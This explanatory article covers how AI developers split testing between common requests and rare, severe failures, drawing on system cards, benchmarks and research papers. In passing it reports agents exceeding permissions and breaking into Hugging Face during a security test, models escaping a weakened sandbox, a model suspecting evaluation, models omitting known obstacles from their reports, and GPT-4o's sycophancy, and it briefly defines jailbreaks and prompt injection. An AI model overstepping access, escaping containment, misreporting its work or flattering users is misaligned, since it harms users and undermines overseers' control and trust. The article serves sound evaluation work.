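# How to divide AI testing between common tasks and rare failures

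## What is the long tail, and why does it make testing hard?

In AI testing, the long tail is the many kinds of request that are each rare but together make up a notable share of what people ask a system to do. Most chatbot users want advice, facts or help with writing, but a few want something that hardly anyone else wants. Developers test a system before release on a limited set of examples. If that set mirrors ordinary use, almost all of it will be common requests, and a request that one user in ten thousand makes will probably be missing. ChatGPT has more than 1 billion users, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), so one in ten thousand is more than 100,000 people.

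### What an evaluation consists of

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a text, and a chatbot writes its answer by drawing from those probabilities one word at a time. The user's message is the prompt and the answer is the output. Because the words are drawn at random, the same prompt can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. An agent is a language model that can also take actions, such as changing a reservation in an airline's database.

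To evaluate such a system, a tester collects prompts, runs the model on each one or more times, has a judge label every output as a failure or not, and turns the labels into a score. The judge can be a person, a program or another model. The usual score is the failure rate, which is the share of outputs over a stated set of requests that count as failures, or the pass rate, which is the share that don't. A headline benchmark is an evaluation that uses a fixed public set of prompts and whose average scores people use to compare models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "task", "trial" and "grader" in its engineering guidance on agents for what others call prompt, sample and judge. It runs several trials of each task because outputs differ between runs.

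*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical case. Its prompts are 313 harmful requests from the public set StrongREJECT, such as a request for help with an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. A model trained to judge the answers scores each one from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of 0.75 or above counts as harmful. That cut-off is a choice, and a different one would give a different failure rate.

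Judges also make plain mistakes, which matter more as failures get rarer. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and a judge labels 99% of conversations correctly. Out of 10,000 conversations, the judge will flag about one dangerous one and about 100 harmless ones. Anthropic also mentions an agent that failed a test as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

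### The mix of requests in real use

A test score measures how a system does on the prompts in the test set, but a developer usually wants to know how it will do on its deployment distribution, which is the mix of requests it receives in real use, including how often each kind occurs.

Software engineers used this idea long before chatbots. John D. Musa, a software manager at Bell Labs in the 1970s, called it the operational profile. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, an article on StickyMinds, he defines it as the complete set of a product's operations, each with its probability of occurring. His example is a phone-forwarding service adapted from an AT&T project. In the version on his slides, Musa (1999) lists answered voice calls to subscribers without a pager at 0.18, unanswered ones at 0.17, fax calls at 0.15, and so on, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. Testers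 then allocate test cases to match the profile. In the article's version, fax calls got 17% of the team's 500 cases, or 85. Musa expected engineers to worry about where to get the probabilities, and answered that the business side of the company usually has the data already and that a rough profile is far better than none.

An engineer can list everything a phone-forwarding service does, but a chatbot accepts any text, so nobody can write the complete list that Musa's definition calls for. Developers have to sort the traffic into categories after it arrives. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) did this for about 1.1 million conversations, using a language model to assign one message from each to one of 24 categories. Three broad topics (practical guidance, writing, and seeking information) made up about 77% of use. Computer programming made up 4.2%, relationships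 and personal reflection 1.9%, and data analysis and role play 0.4% each. Consumer accounts sent 2.627 billion messages a day in June 2025, so a 0.4% share is roughly 10 million messages a day.

The tail looks longer when requests are sorted into finer categories. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of chatbot conversations, uses 36 subtopics. Each makes up less than a tenth of the total, and the smallest include politics and elections at 0.3%, news at 0.2% and fan fiction at 0.1%. Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by work activity, into 333 categories, but each category still covers many different requests. "Data analysis" includes both averaging a column of numbers and checking the dosing data of a drug trial, and a model may be good at one and poor at the other. A group of requests that testers sample and report separately is called a slice, or a stratum in statistics, and a broad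 slice can hide many rare kinds of request.

The mix of tasks also changes over time. In the ChatGPT data, writing fell from 36% of use in July 2024 to 24% a year later, while images and other media grew from 2% to just over 7%. By the second quarter of 2026, the media share was 7.8%, and it was above 10% in Brazil and Colombia. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) adds that people double the number of distinct tasks they have tried within six months of signing up, and that over half of active users now write mainly in a language other than English. A test set that accurately reflects last year's traffic is therefore already somewhat out of date. Even a fresh sample can be incomplete. Chatterji and colleagues left out minors, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and everyone who had opted out of sharing data for training. There is no reason to think those groups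 ask for the same things as everyone else.

Even if a test set had exactly the right mix of prompts, it would still contain far fewer than a model receives in real use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. A set of 1,000 prompts has about one prompt for every 2.6 million requests ChatGPT received per day in June 2025. A test can miss failures because its prompts differ from real ones or because it has too few prompts, and the paper treats these as separate problems. Better sampling helps only with the first.

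### Two kinds of rarity

A failure can be rare because the request is rare. Hardly anyone asks a booking agent to cancel a group reservation with a non-refundable deposit, but the agent may get that request wrong one time in 20. A failure can also be rare because the agent gets a common request wrong only occasionally, by chance. Thousands of people a day ask when their flight leaves, and one answer in 10,000 gives the wrong day.

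Researchers describe the unlucky draw with the per-prompt failure probability, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt is a failure. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability, and Angell and colleagues call it query risk. A tester can measure it by giving the model the same prompt many times and counting the failures. Repeating a prompt won't find the group reservation, which requires a new prompt. But a tester who tries thousands of new prompts once each will rarely see a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

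Most testing has gone into finding new prompts, and Angell and colleagues set out to show that this misses harmful answers a model gives only rarely to the same prompt. They first had five small open models answer each of 313 harmful requests once, always taking the most probable next word. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. Then they drew 10,000 answers to every request, with no trick wording, and found at least one harmful answer for 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B, which had tied with Llama at 1.6%, rose to 63.9%, about 10 points below Llama. Errors by the judge may account for some of the rise, since a judge that mislabels one safe answer in 10,000 would flag well over half of all safe prompts at least once. But such errors can't easily explain the whole gap, because the same judge flagged none of Olmo's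 answers to 82% of the requests.

An average failure rate doesn't show whether failures are concentrated in a few prompts or spread across all of them. Suppose two systems each fail once in 10,000 requests. In the first, one kind of prompt, which makes up one request in 10,000, fails every time. In the second, every prompt fails once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues distinguish the two with behaviour frequency, the share of prompts whose failure probability is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one half, behaviour frequency is one in 10,000 for the first system and zero for the second. A developer can find and fix the broken prompt in the first system but has no such target in the second.

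For harms where even one failure is too many, the two systems are about equally bad. The quantity of interest there is the chance of at least one failure among n requests with failure probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each answered once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. It grows quickly with n. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The model would produce one harmful answer a day on average, and by the formula it would produce at least one on nearly two days in three.

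### How often, and how bad

Failures also differ in severity, which is how much harm one failure of a given kind does. Severity may be unrelated to how often the failure happens. The expected harm from a group of requests is the number of requests times the failure rate times the severity.

In an invented example, a travel company's booking agent gets 1,000,000 requests a month, of three kinds. Harm is in arbitrary units, with a failed lookup set at 1.

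| Kind of request | Requests a month | Failure rate | Failures | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookups | 900,000 (90%) | 1% | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 |
| Booking changes | 99,000 (9.9%) | 2% | 1,980 | 10 | 19,800 |
| Irreversible cancellations | 1,000 (0.1%) | 5% | 50 | 1,000 | 50,000 |

Cancellations account for fewer than one failure in 200, and for about 63% of the harm. Now let the company test the agent on 1,000 requests in proportion to use, as Musa's method would have it. The sample contains 900 lookups, 99 booking changes and one cancellation. Nineteen times out of 20 the agent will handle that one cancellation correctly, and the company will learn next to nothing about the group that does most of the damage. (How it should have split its 1,000 tests is a separate calculation.)

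The overall pass rate, 98.9%, is also a poor guide to what needs repair. Eliminating every failed lookup would raise it to 99.8% but reduce harm by only 11%. Eliminating every failed cancellation would raise it by only 0.005 percentage points but reduce harm by 63%.

These results depend heavily on the severity figures, which in practice are the least certain numbers in the table. A company can count its requests, but it has to argue about how much worse a lost honeymoon is than a wrong departure time. If a wrongful cancellation did 100 units of harm instead of 1,000, cancellations would account for only about 15% of the total harm.

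Musa's field had a rule of thumb for weighing a failure's cost against its frequency. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology reproduce his table of tolerable failure rates. A failure that costs $1 may happen once an hour, and one that costs $1,000 may happen once in a thousand hours, or about every six weeks. A failure that kills hundreds of people and costs over a billion dollars may happen once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. In every row, the dollar cost times the frequency is about a dollar an hour. Musa based the frequency of tests mainly on use and then adjusted it for critical operations, so his testing was not strictly proportional to use.

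Real chatbots also have rare cases like the cancellations. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A proportional sample of 1,000 messages would contain, on average, half a message with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At the volume of June 2025, 0.05% is about 1.3 million messages a day. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect, so these figures are rough. Some are hard to recognise from a single message because, as OpenAI notes elsewhere, a request that looks ordinary can mean something different after earlier signs of distress.

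### Measuring failures and finding them

Testing can have two aims, estimation and discovery. Estimation measures how often failures occur. It needs prompts that represent real use, or that differ from it in known ways, because otherwise the result doesn't show the failure rate in real use. Discovery looks for failures, or kinds of failure, that nobody has yet seen. Testers can therefore choose prompts that seem likely to cause failures, even if they are not typical.

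OpenAI's tests for sensitive conversations lean towards finding failures rather than measuring how often they occur. The company's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built the tests around cases its existing models were getting wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. On more than 1,000 hard conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated judge found that the October 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as desired 91% of the time, against 77% for the previous version. The remaining 9% is not an estimate of the failure rate among real users in distress.

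A set of hard cases can show that a model has improved but overstate by how much. OpenAI tested three areas on hard sets and also estimated the change in real traffic. The hard sets got the direction right in all three but overstated the gain in two. Failures involving self-harm fell by about 61% on the hard set and by an estimated 65% in real traffic. For other mental health emergencies, compliance on the hard set rose from 27% to 92%, so failures fell by 89%, compared with an estimated 65% in real traffic. For emotional reliance on the chatbot, failures fell by 94% on the hard set, compared with an estimate of about 80% in real traffic. All of these numbers are OpenAI's own, and the traffic estimates depend on detecting the right conversations.

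The opposite mistake is to rely on a representative sample to find rare requests that nobody anticipated. The booking company knew its three kinds of request before it began. Suppose it missed a fourth kind, such as requests to move a booking into a dead relative's name, which arrives ten times a month. A proportional sample of 1,000 requests has about a 1% chance of including even one.

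## How do developers decide what to test?

The booking company could test only the kinds of request it had thought of. Real developers get ideas for tests from records of use, lists of hazards, company policy, law, wage statistics, past failures, and experts who attack the model on purpose. If none of these sources points to a failure, developers probably won't test for it, however many tests they run.

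### Records of real use

Anthropic built a tool called Clio to learn what people ask Claude, because their conversations are private and far too numerous to read. A language model first summarizes each conversation, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024). Software then converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and groups the similar ones. A language model gives each group a title without personal details and sorts the groups into broader ones. Staff see the groups and their sizes but not the conversations. In a million conversations with Claude, the largest group was building web and mobile apps, at just over 10%. Much smaller groups included dream interpretation and crossword hints.

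A tester can draw prompts from every group of conversations Clio identifies, or look for groups that no existing test covers. The grouping seems accurate, at least for known topics. On artificial conversations, Clio recovered the right topic 94% of the time. But it hides any group with too few users, because a very rare topic could identify a person, so testers can't see many of the rare topics.

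Records of use also go out of date as the mix of requests changes, and test results depend on which prompts developers take from them. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), developers across the industry usually pick test prompts for being difficult, severe or adversarial, and tend to favour contexts where a problem has already occurred. A test set drawn entirely from real traffic can therefore still be very different from that traffic as a whole.

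### Hazards, policies and laws

Some failures would do so much damage that developers don't want to wait for them to appear in the records. They start instead from a threat model, which describes who could cause harm with a system and what help they would need from it. Anthropic, for example, separates help with making known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with making new ones (CB-2). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 places the model at CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, below CB-2.

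Tests of this kind often need experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes results from an exercise in which teams worked on biology problems with Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's November 2026 model. Of the 16 people given a task about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 said they could not have finished it within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The first two results are opinions about what people could have done unaided, which are easy to get wrong. thezvi also complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have put the model over the CB-2 threshold.

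Policies and laws give testers a longer list of harms, most of them less extreme. For *AIR-Bench 2024*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) sorted the risks named in 8 government regulations and 16 company policies into four levels, from four broad headings, such as content safety, down to 314 specific categories. The benchmark has 5,694 prompts, or about 18 per category. The categories make gaps in testing easy to spot, and a regulator can trace each prompt back to a rule. But a category is on the list because somebody wrote a rule about it, and the number of prompts doesn't measure how often people make such requests or how much harm the requests cause. Eighteen prompts can also easily miss a rare failure, since a model that fails on 2% of the requests in a category would pass all 18 about 70% of the time.

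Anthropic also bases many of its tests on its Usage Policy, the rules that its customers agree to. Reporting results by category matters because a model can improve in one category and get worse in another. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on tracking and surveillance and on influence operations, so a company that tested only biological weapons would have reported an improvement and missed the declines.

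### Work that people pay for

Developers who want to know whether a model is useful need some way to choose among thousands of jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) chose jobs for *GDPval* by their economic value. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product, then picked up to five occupations in each with the largest total wages. They considered only occupations that people do mostly on a computer, which they defined as those where at least 60% of the tasks in a US government database involved no physical work. This gave 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, based on their own work.

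Wages determined which occupations were included, but not how many tasks each one received. Registered nurses and private detectives have 30 tasks each, although there are vastly more nurses. An average over all the tasks therefore doesn't reflect the mix of work in the economy, and it reflects what people ask a chatbot even less. The method leaves out manual work, small occupations and everything people do outside paid work, and Chatterji and colleagues found that more than 70% of ChatGPT messages were unrelated to work.

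OpenAI has since added a second version of GDPval, with longer pieces of work from real projects in fields such as consulting and finance, and a separate test called LifeVal for difficult everyday tasks (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Wages and everyday usefulness are poor guides to how severe a failure would be. A mistake on a task worth $50 can cost $50,000.

### Past failures and expert attackers

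A regression test repeats a case that once went wrong, to check that the fault hasn't come back. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training) from earlier rounds of testing. For a later model, GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a test for made-up facts that uses cases that users flagged.

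OpenAI also turned its best-known accident into a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*, an article in the Russian-language news site The Insider, reports that OpenAI recreated the situation and ran Astra in it without the usual safeguards. Astra never exceeded its permissions, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did in 48% of cases. The difference is large, but it comes from a single kind of situation, which OpenAI had a strong reason to fix. Within a week of releasing Astra, OpenAI revised the model's system card to explain how its alignment tests relate to the model's training, and to warn that seeing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

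Developers can test models on software flaws that security researchers have published. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 published flaws. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Because the answers are public, a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI worried about this when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, so its staff built a new version. They used 20 serious flaws that became known more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

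Expert red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, can find failures that no list contains because they can follow up anything that looks odd. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the underlying model. OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that makes attack tools. Both people and automated attackers now do this kind of search. What a red team finds depends on its skills and time. If a chemist gets a dangerous answer after trying for three hours, the developer learns that the model can give that answer, but not how many users will get it.

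### The tests in recent system cards

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in a system card, a long document released with each major model. The table below sorts some of the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic reported between September and November 2026. The OpenAI tests come from its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The Anthropic tests cover Opus 5.5 and two November releases, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards.

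| Test | Developer | Source of the cases | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Benchmarks | OpenAI | Real conversations that earlier models handled badly | Safe answers to hard cases |
| Tests for users under 18 | OpenAI | Hard cases from real use, judged by rules for teenagers | Safe answers to hard cases |
| Fixed jailbreak set | OpenAI | Attacks that other models wrote against older GPT models | Refusals under attack |
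| Multi-turn jailbreaks | OpenAI | Attackers based on red-team exercises | Whether the model withstands every one of n attacks |
| Simulated coding work | OpenAI | More than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company | Flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with the previous model |
| Chemical and biological tests | Anthropic | Threat model | What the model is able to do |
| Usage Policy tests | Anthropic | Company policy | Harmless answers to risky requests |
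| Rediscovery of software flaws | Anthropic | 1,829 published flaws | Share of flaws found |
| Weakened sandbox | Anthropic | More than 1,800 scenarios, most of which only an escape could solve | Use of files or passwords outside the permitted area |
| Filter blocks | Anthropic | Early testing in its own products | Change in how often filters block a request |

Only the simulated coding work and the filter blocks come close to measuring how often something happens in ordinary use, and the published results for both are comparisons. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5.2's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's. A fall of half could mean going from two failures in a hundred to one, or from two in a million to one, and a company would treat those very differently. (OpenAI has also tried to predict actual rates by replaying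 past conversations with a new model.)

The other results come from difficult tests and, like OpenAI's earlier scores on sensitive conversations, are not rates in normal traffic. In one test, Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed-off area in which an agent is supposed to stay, and in most scenarios the model could succeed only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. These figures are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often agents escape in real use. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that it was being tested, which, Anthropic says, makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

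Even comparisons between models can mislead when the test cases come from an older model's failures, as they do in the Production Benchmarks. A new model that is no safer overall, but fails on different prompts, would score better than the old one on such a set. The fixed jailbreak set has the same problem because its prompts come from attacks on past GPT models, and OpenAI says the older models' low scores there are expected. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which helps show whether Astra learned to resist attacks beyond those it trained on but doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

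A very high score can also look more reassuring than it should, because an attacker can try many times. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as a web page. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests, up from an earlier 96.23%. If every attack had the same independent chance of working, the formula for aggregate risk implies that an attacker with 100 tries would get through at least once about 19% of the time, down from about 98%. OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test accounts for repeated attempts by counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the n attacks.

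Developers add tests as they notice new problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a section on "blocker deception". thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the two new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. A test that only checks whether the finished work is correct could easily miss these omissions.

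### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had done well on its tests but turned out to be badly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong.

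A change in training was part of the cause. OpenAI had started to reward the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, and it believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, staff ran their usual automated tests, and the results generally looked good. They also ran an A/B test, in which they gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people on the old version. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

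After talking to the model, a few of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. They did not call the problem sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process had no test for it, although the company's written rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

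More users in the A/B test would probably not have helped. People often like flattery, so a test of whether they liked the answers would tend to reward the problem behaviour. Training on thumbs-up ratings had the same weakness, so the test was a poor check on the training. A larger sample of real conversations would not have helped either unless the judge counted flattery as a failure. When developers decide what to test, they also decide what the judge looks for, which can matter more than the choice of prompts.

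OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let some users try new versions early and comment on them. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception, unreliability and bad personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B results are good. The sycophancy tests guard against a repeat of that failure. Blocking releases over behaviour problems could help with failures that nobody has named yet, if managers follow the policy when a release is due.

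### Whether tests built from past errors fall behind

In *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time*, Chang, Shen and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) say they think developers rely too much on fixing failures one at a time. In their example from self-driving cars, a car crashed in 2023 into a parked fire engine that had its lights on, and someone died. They found no later reports of crashes with fire engines, which suggests to them that the developer fixed that specific problem. In 2025 the same driving system was involved in a potentially fatal crash with a parked school bus that also had its lights on. They argue that the developer should have treated the first crash as a failure to stop for any public service vehicle parked in traffic with people nearby, a group whose tests would have included school buses.

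They back this up with a simple mathematical model. Suppose there are M situations that a system gets wrong, and one of the M turns up at random in each round of use. If the developer hasn't yet fixed it, a repair works with probability p_R. When s faults remain, the chance of fixing one in the next round is s × p_R / M, so the developer waits M / (s × p_R) rounds on average. Adding up the waits until no faults remain gives the expected total:

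(M / p_R) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M)

Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after people who try to complete a set of coupons and keep getting duplicates. With 1,000 faults and repairs that work half the time, the developer needs about 15,000 rounds. The first 500 faults take about 1,400 of those rounds, and the last ten take about 5,900.

Suppose the faults fall into K equal groups and a successful repair fixes a whole group. The same formula applies, with K in place of M and a new probability of success, p_P, in place of p_R. With 100 groups of ten faults and a p_P of 25%, the total falls to about 2,100 rounds. Repairing groups remains faster in this example unless p_P is below about 3.5%.

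The formula is correct, but the result depends on whether the faults in each group really have something in common. If the 1,000 faults are all unrelated, each group has one member, and at the same 25% success rate the developer would need about 30,000 rounds, twice as many as with single repairs. Before the second crash, a developer might just as reasonably have grouped the fire engine with other red vehicles, or with other vehicles that have flashing lights, as with school buses. Chang and colleagues accept that their approach loses its advantage when the grouping is weak or when group repairs are much harder.

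The model also assumes that every fault is equally common, whereas in real use common faults turn up first. A developer who waits for incidents will therefore deal fairly quickly with the failures that affect the most people. Waiting may be good enough for an agent that sometimes gives a wrong departure time, but it would be a poor way to find out about irreversible cancellations.

Tests based on incidents are worth keeping because a real incident proves that a failure can happen, while an imagined failure may never occur. Such tests also fit the way software teams already work and produce quick, visible progress, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. Old weaknesses can also return. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, said it saw jailbreak resistance get worse in the GPT-6.2 models and had to adjust how readily they refuse high-risk requests. A sensible developer would keep the original case as a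 regression test and write new tests for situations that resemble it in different ways. For sycophancy, the tests could check whether a model praises a bad business plan and whether it agrees with a user who is wrong about a medicine.

### What official rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show they comply. Developers who sign its safety chapter must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks their model could pose, and write scenarios for how each could lead to harm.

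The code requires evaluations to be at least as good as the state of the art, and their results must be a reasonable guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Developers must also include open-ended testing for behaviour that nobody expected. But they can choose among question sets, red teams, simulations and other methods, and the code does not say how many prompts to use or how to divide them between common and rare requests. Its safety chapter is about large-scale harm, so it mostly would not cover a chatbot that often gives people the wrong day for their flight.

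The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) covers all kinds of AI systems. It advises organisations to map a system's risks in its particular setting and start by measuring the most significant ones. It also recommends that they test performance under conditions similar to real use, keep looking for risks they did not anticipate, and record any risk they cannot or will not measure. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) adds that a good result on an exam designed for people, such as a professional licensing test, does not guarantee that a system is valid or reliable.

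To follow NIST's advice, the booking company would need to test its agent on realistic requests and give early attention to irreversible cancellations. It would still have to decide how many of its 1,000 tests should cover those cancellations.

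## What does a headline benchmark score leave out?

The booking company might skip most of its own testing and choose an agent by its score on a public benchmark. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that looks suitable, with 507 tasks covering retail, travel bookings, auto insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. A language model plays the customer or employee, the agent changes records in a database, and a program then checks for wrong, missing or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 came first, succeeding in 66.5% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came second with 65.4%. The standard errors are almost two points, so the two are effectively tied.

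On travel bookings alone, GPT-5.4 succeeded 68% of the time and Opus 5 succeeded 50% of the time. A travel company that chose between them by overall score would have picked Opus 5, even though it was worse at booking travel.

### Who sets the weights

An overall score is a weighted average of the scores on each slice:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s is the pass rate on a slice and w is that slice's share of the tasks. A benchmark's makers choose these shares, which in real use depend on customers. Li and colleagues wrote roughly 100 tasks for each kind of business, so bookings make up 21% of the tasks. If that share were above about 25%, and the other four kinds kept their relative proportions, GPT-5.4 would rank first.

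The makers also decide which slices to include. *GRADUS* (2026) reports an average success rate of 90% for Claude Opus 4.5 on τ²-bench, a customer service benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks. A later banking domain in the same family of benchmarks leaves the bank's policy out of the agent's instructions, and *Learning on the Job* (2026) puts published results for the best models there at around 25%. If an agent scored 90% in each of three domains, adding a fourth where it scored 25% would lower its average to 74% without any change in the agent.

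An overall score can also hide weak slices behind strong ones. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 69% of retail runs and 8% of insurance runs, but its overall score of 32% was far from both. Results on a slice as small as the booking company's irreversible cancellations would barely change the overall score.

Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, object to averaging over examples, over contexts and over types of error. If people appear in only a few of the images in a test set, errors on people will barely affect the score. A test of whether a vision system recognises stop signs usually ignores whether a pedestrian is standing next to the sign. Mistaking a person for an animal counts the same as mistaking a cat for a dog. Weighting the examples better would fix the first problem,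 but the other two require testers to record more about each case than whether the system got it right.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Even on a single task, an agent with a high average success rate may be unlikely to succeed every time. If it has a 90% chance of success on each independent run, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is only about 43% (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of τ²-bench, introduced a measure of this called pass^k ("pass hat k"), which is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k runs of a task, averaged over the tasks. The older and similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which suits programmers who can try several answers and keep one that works.

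A tester who runs a task n times and sees c successes can estimate pass^k by taking every possible group of k runs and finding the share in which all k succeeded:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimated chance of three successes in a row is C(8, 3)/C(10, 3) = 56/120, or 47%.

In the retail part of τ-bench, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of single runs, but its pass^8, the share of tasks it completed in all eight attempts, was below 25%. The agent was set to choose its most probable words, but the simulated customer phrased things differently each time, as real customers would. If every task had a 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others. *GRADUS* shows the same pattern to a lesser degree. Opus 4.5 averaged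 90%, which would imply a pass^3 of 73% if all tasks were equally hard, but the actual figure was 82%.

If p is an agent's success rate on a task, pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. It is always at least the average p raised to the power k, and the two are equal only when every task has the same p. An agent that always succeeds on nine tasks and always fails on the tenth scores 90% on both the average and pass^8. Comparing pass^k with the average therefore gives testers another way, besides behaviour frequency, to tell concentrated failures from scattered ones.

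Newer models still differ a great deal in how consistently they succeed. On the tasks written by Li and colleagues, Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of tasks. Kimi-K3, an open model, averaged 57.4% but succeeded in all 20 runs on only 17.6%. The two models are 9 points apart on average but 30 points apart on tasks they completed every time. A smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its success was partly luck on more than three-quarters of them. *Bank-World* (2026) reports an even wider gap, though on only 25 multi-turn tasks. A Grok model completed 22 of them at least once in eight attempts, but none all eight times.

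The average success rate is sometimes a better measure than pass^k. Most travellers cancel a given booking once, so a company can use the average to estimate how many of them will have trouble. Pass^k matters more to a business that runs the same job every night, or to a manager deciding which jobs an agent can do unattended. Pass^k also falls as k rises, unless the agent always passes or always fails each task, so a low pass^20 may be partly due to the choice of k.

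Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability more broadly. They ran 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of research and web-browsing tasks. They repeated each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail, and asked the agents how confident they were. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much more than reliability. The agents mostly coped with tool failures, but many did worse on reworded instructions. The researchers left out 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, in which others had found errors such as wrong answers in the key. An average score that includes those tasks counts such errors as the agent's failures.

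Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)². It is 0 when p is one half and 1 when p is 0 or 1, so an agent that fails every time gets a perfect consistency score. This may partly explain why smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on consistency, though Rabanser and colleagues suggest instead that larger models know more ways to attempt a task.

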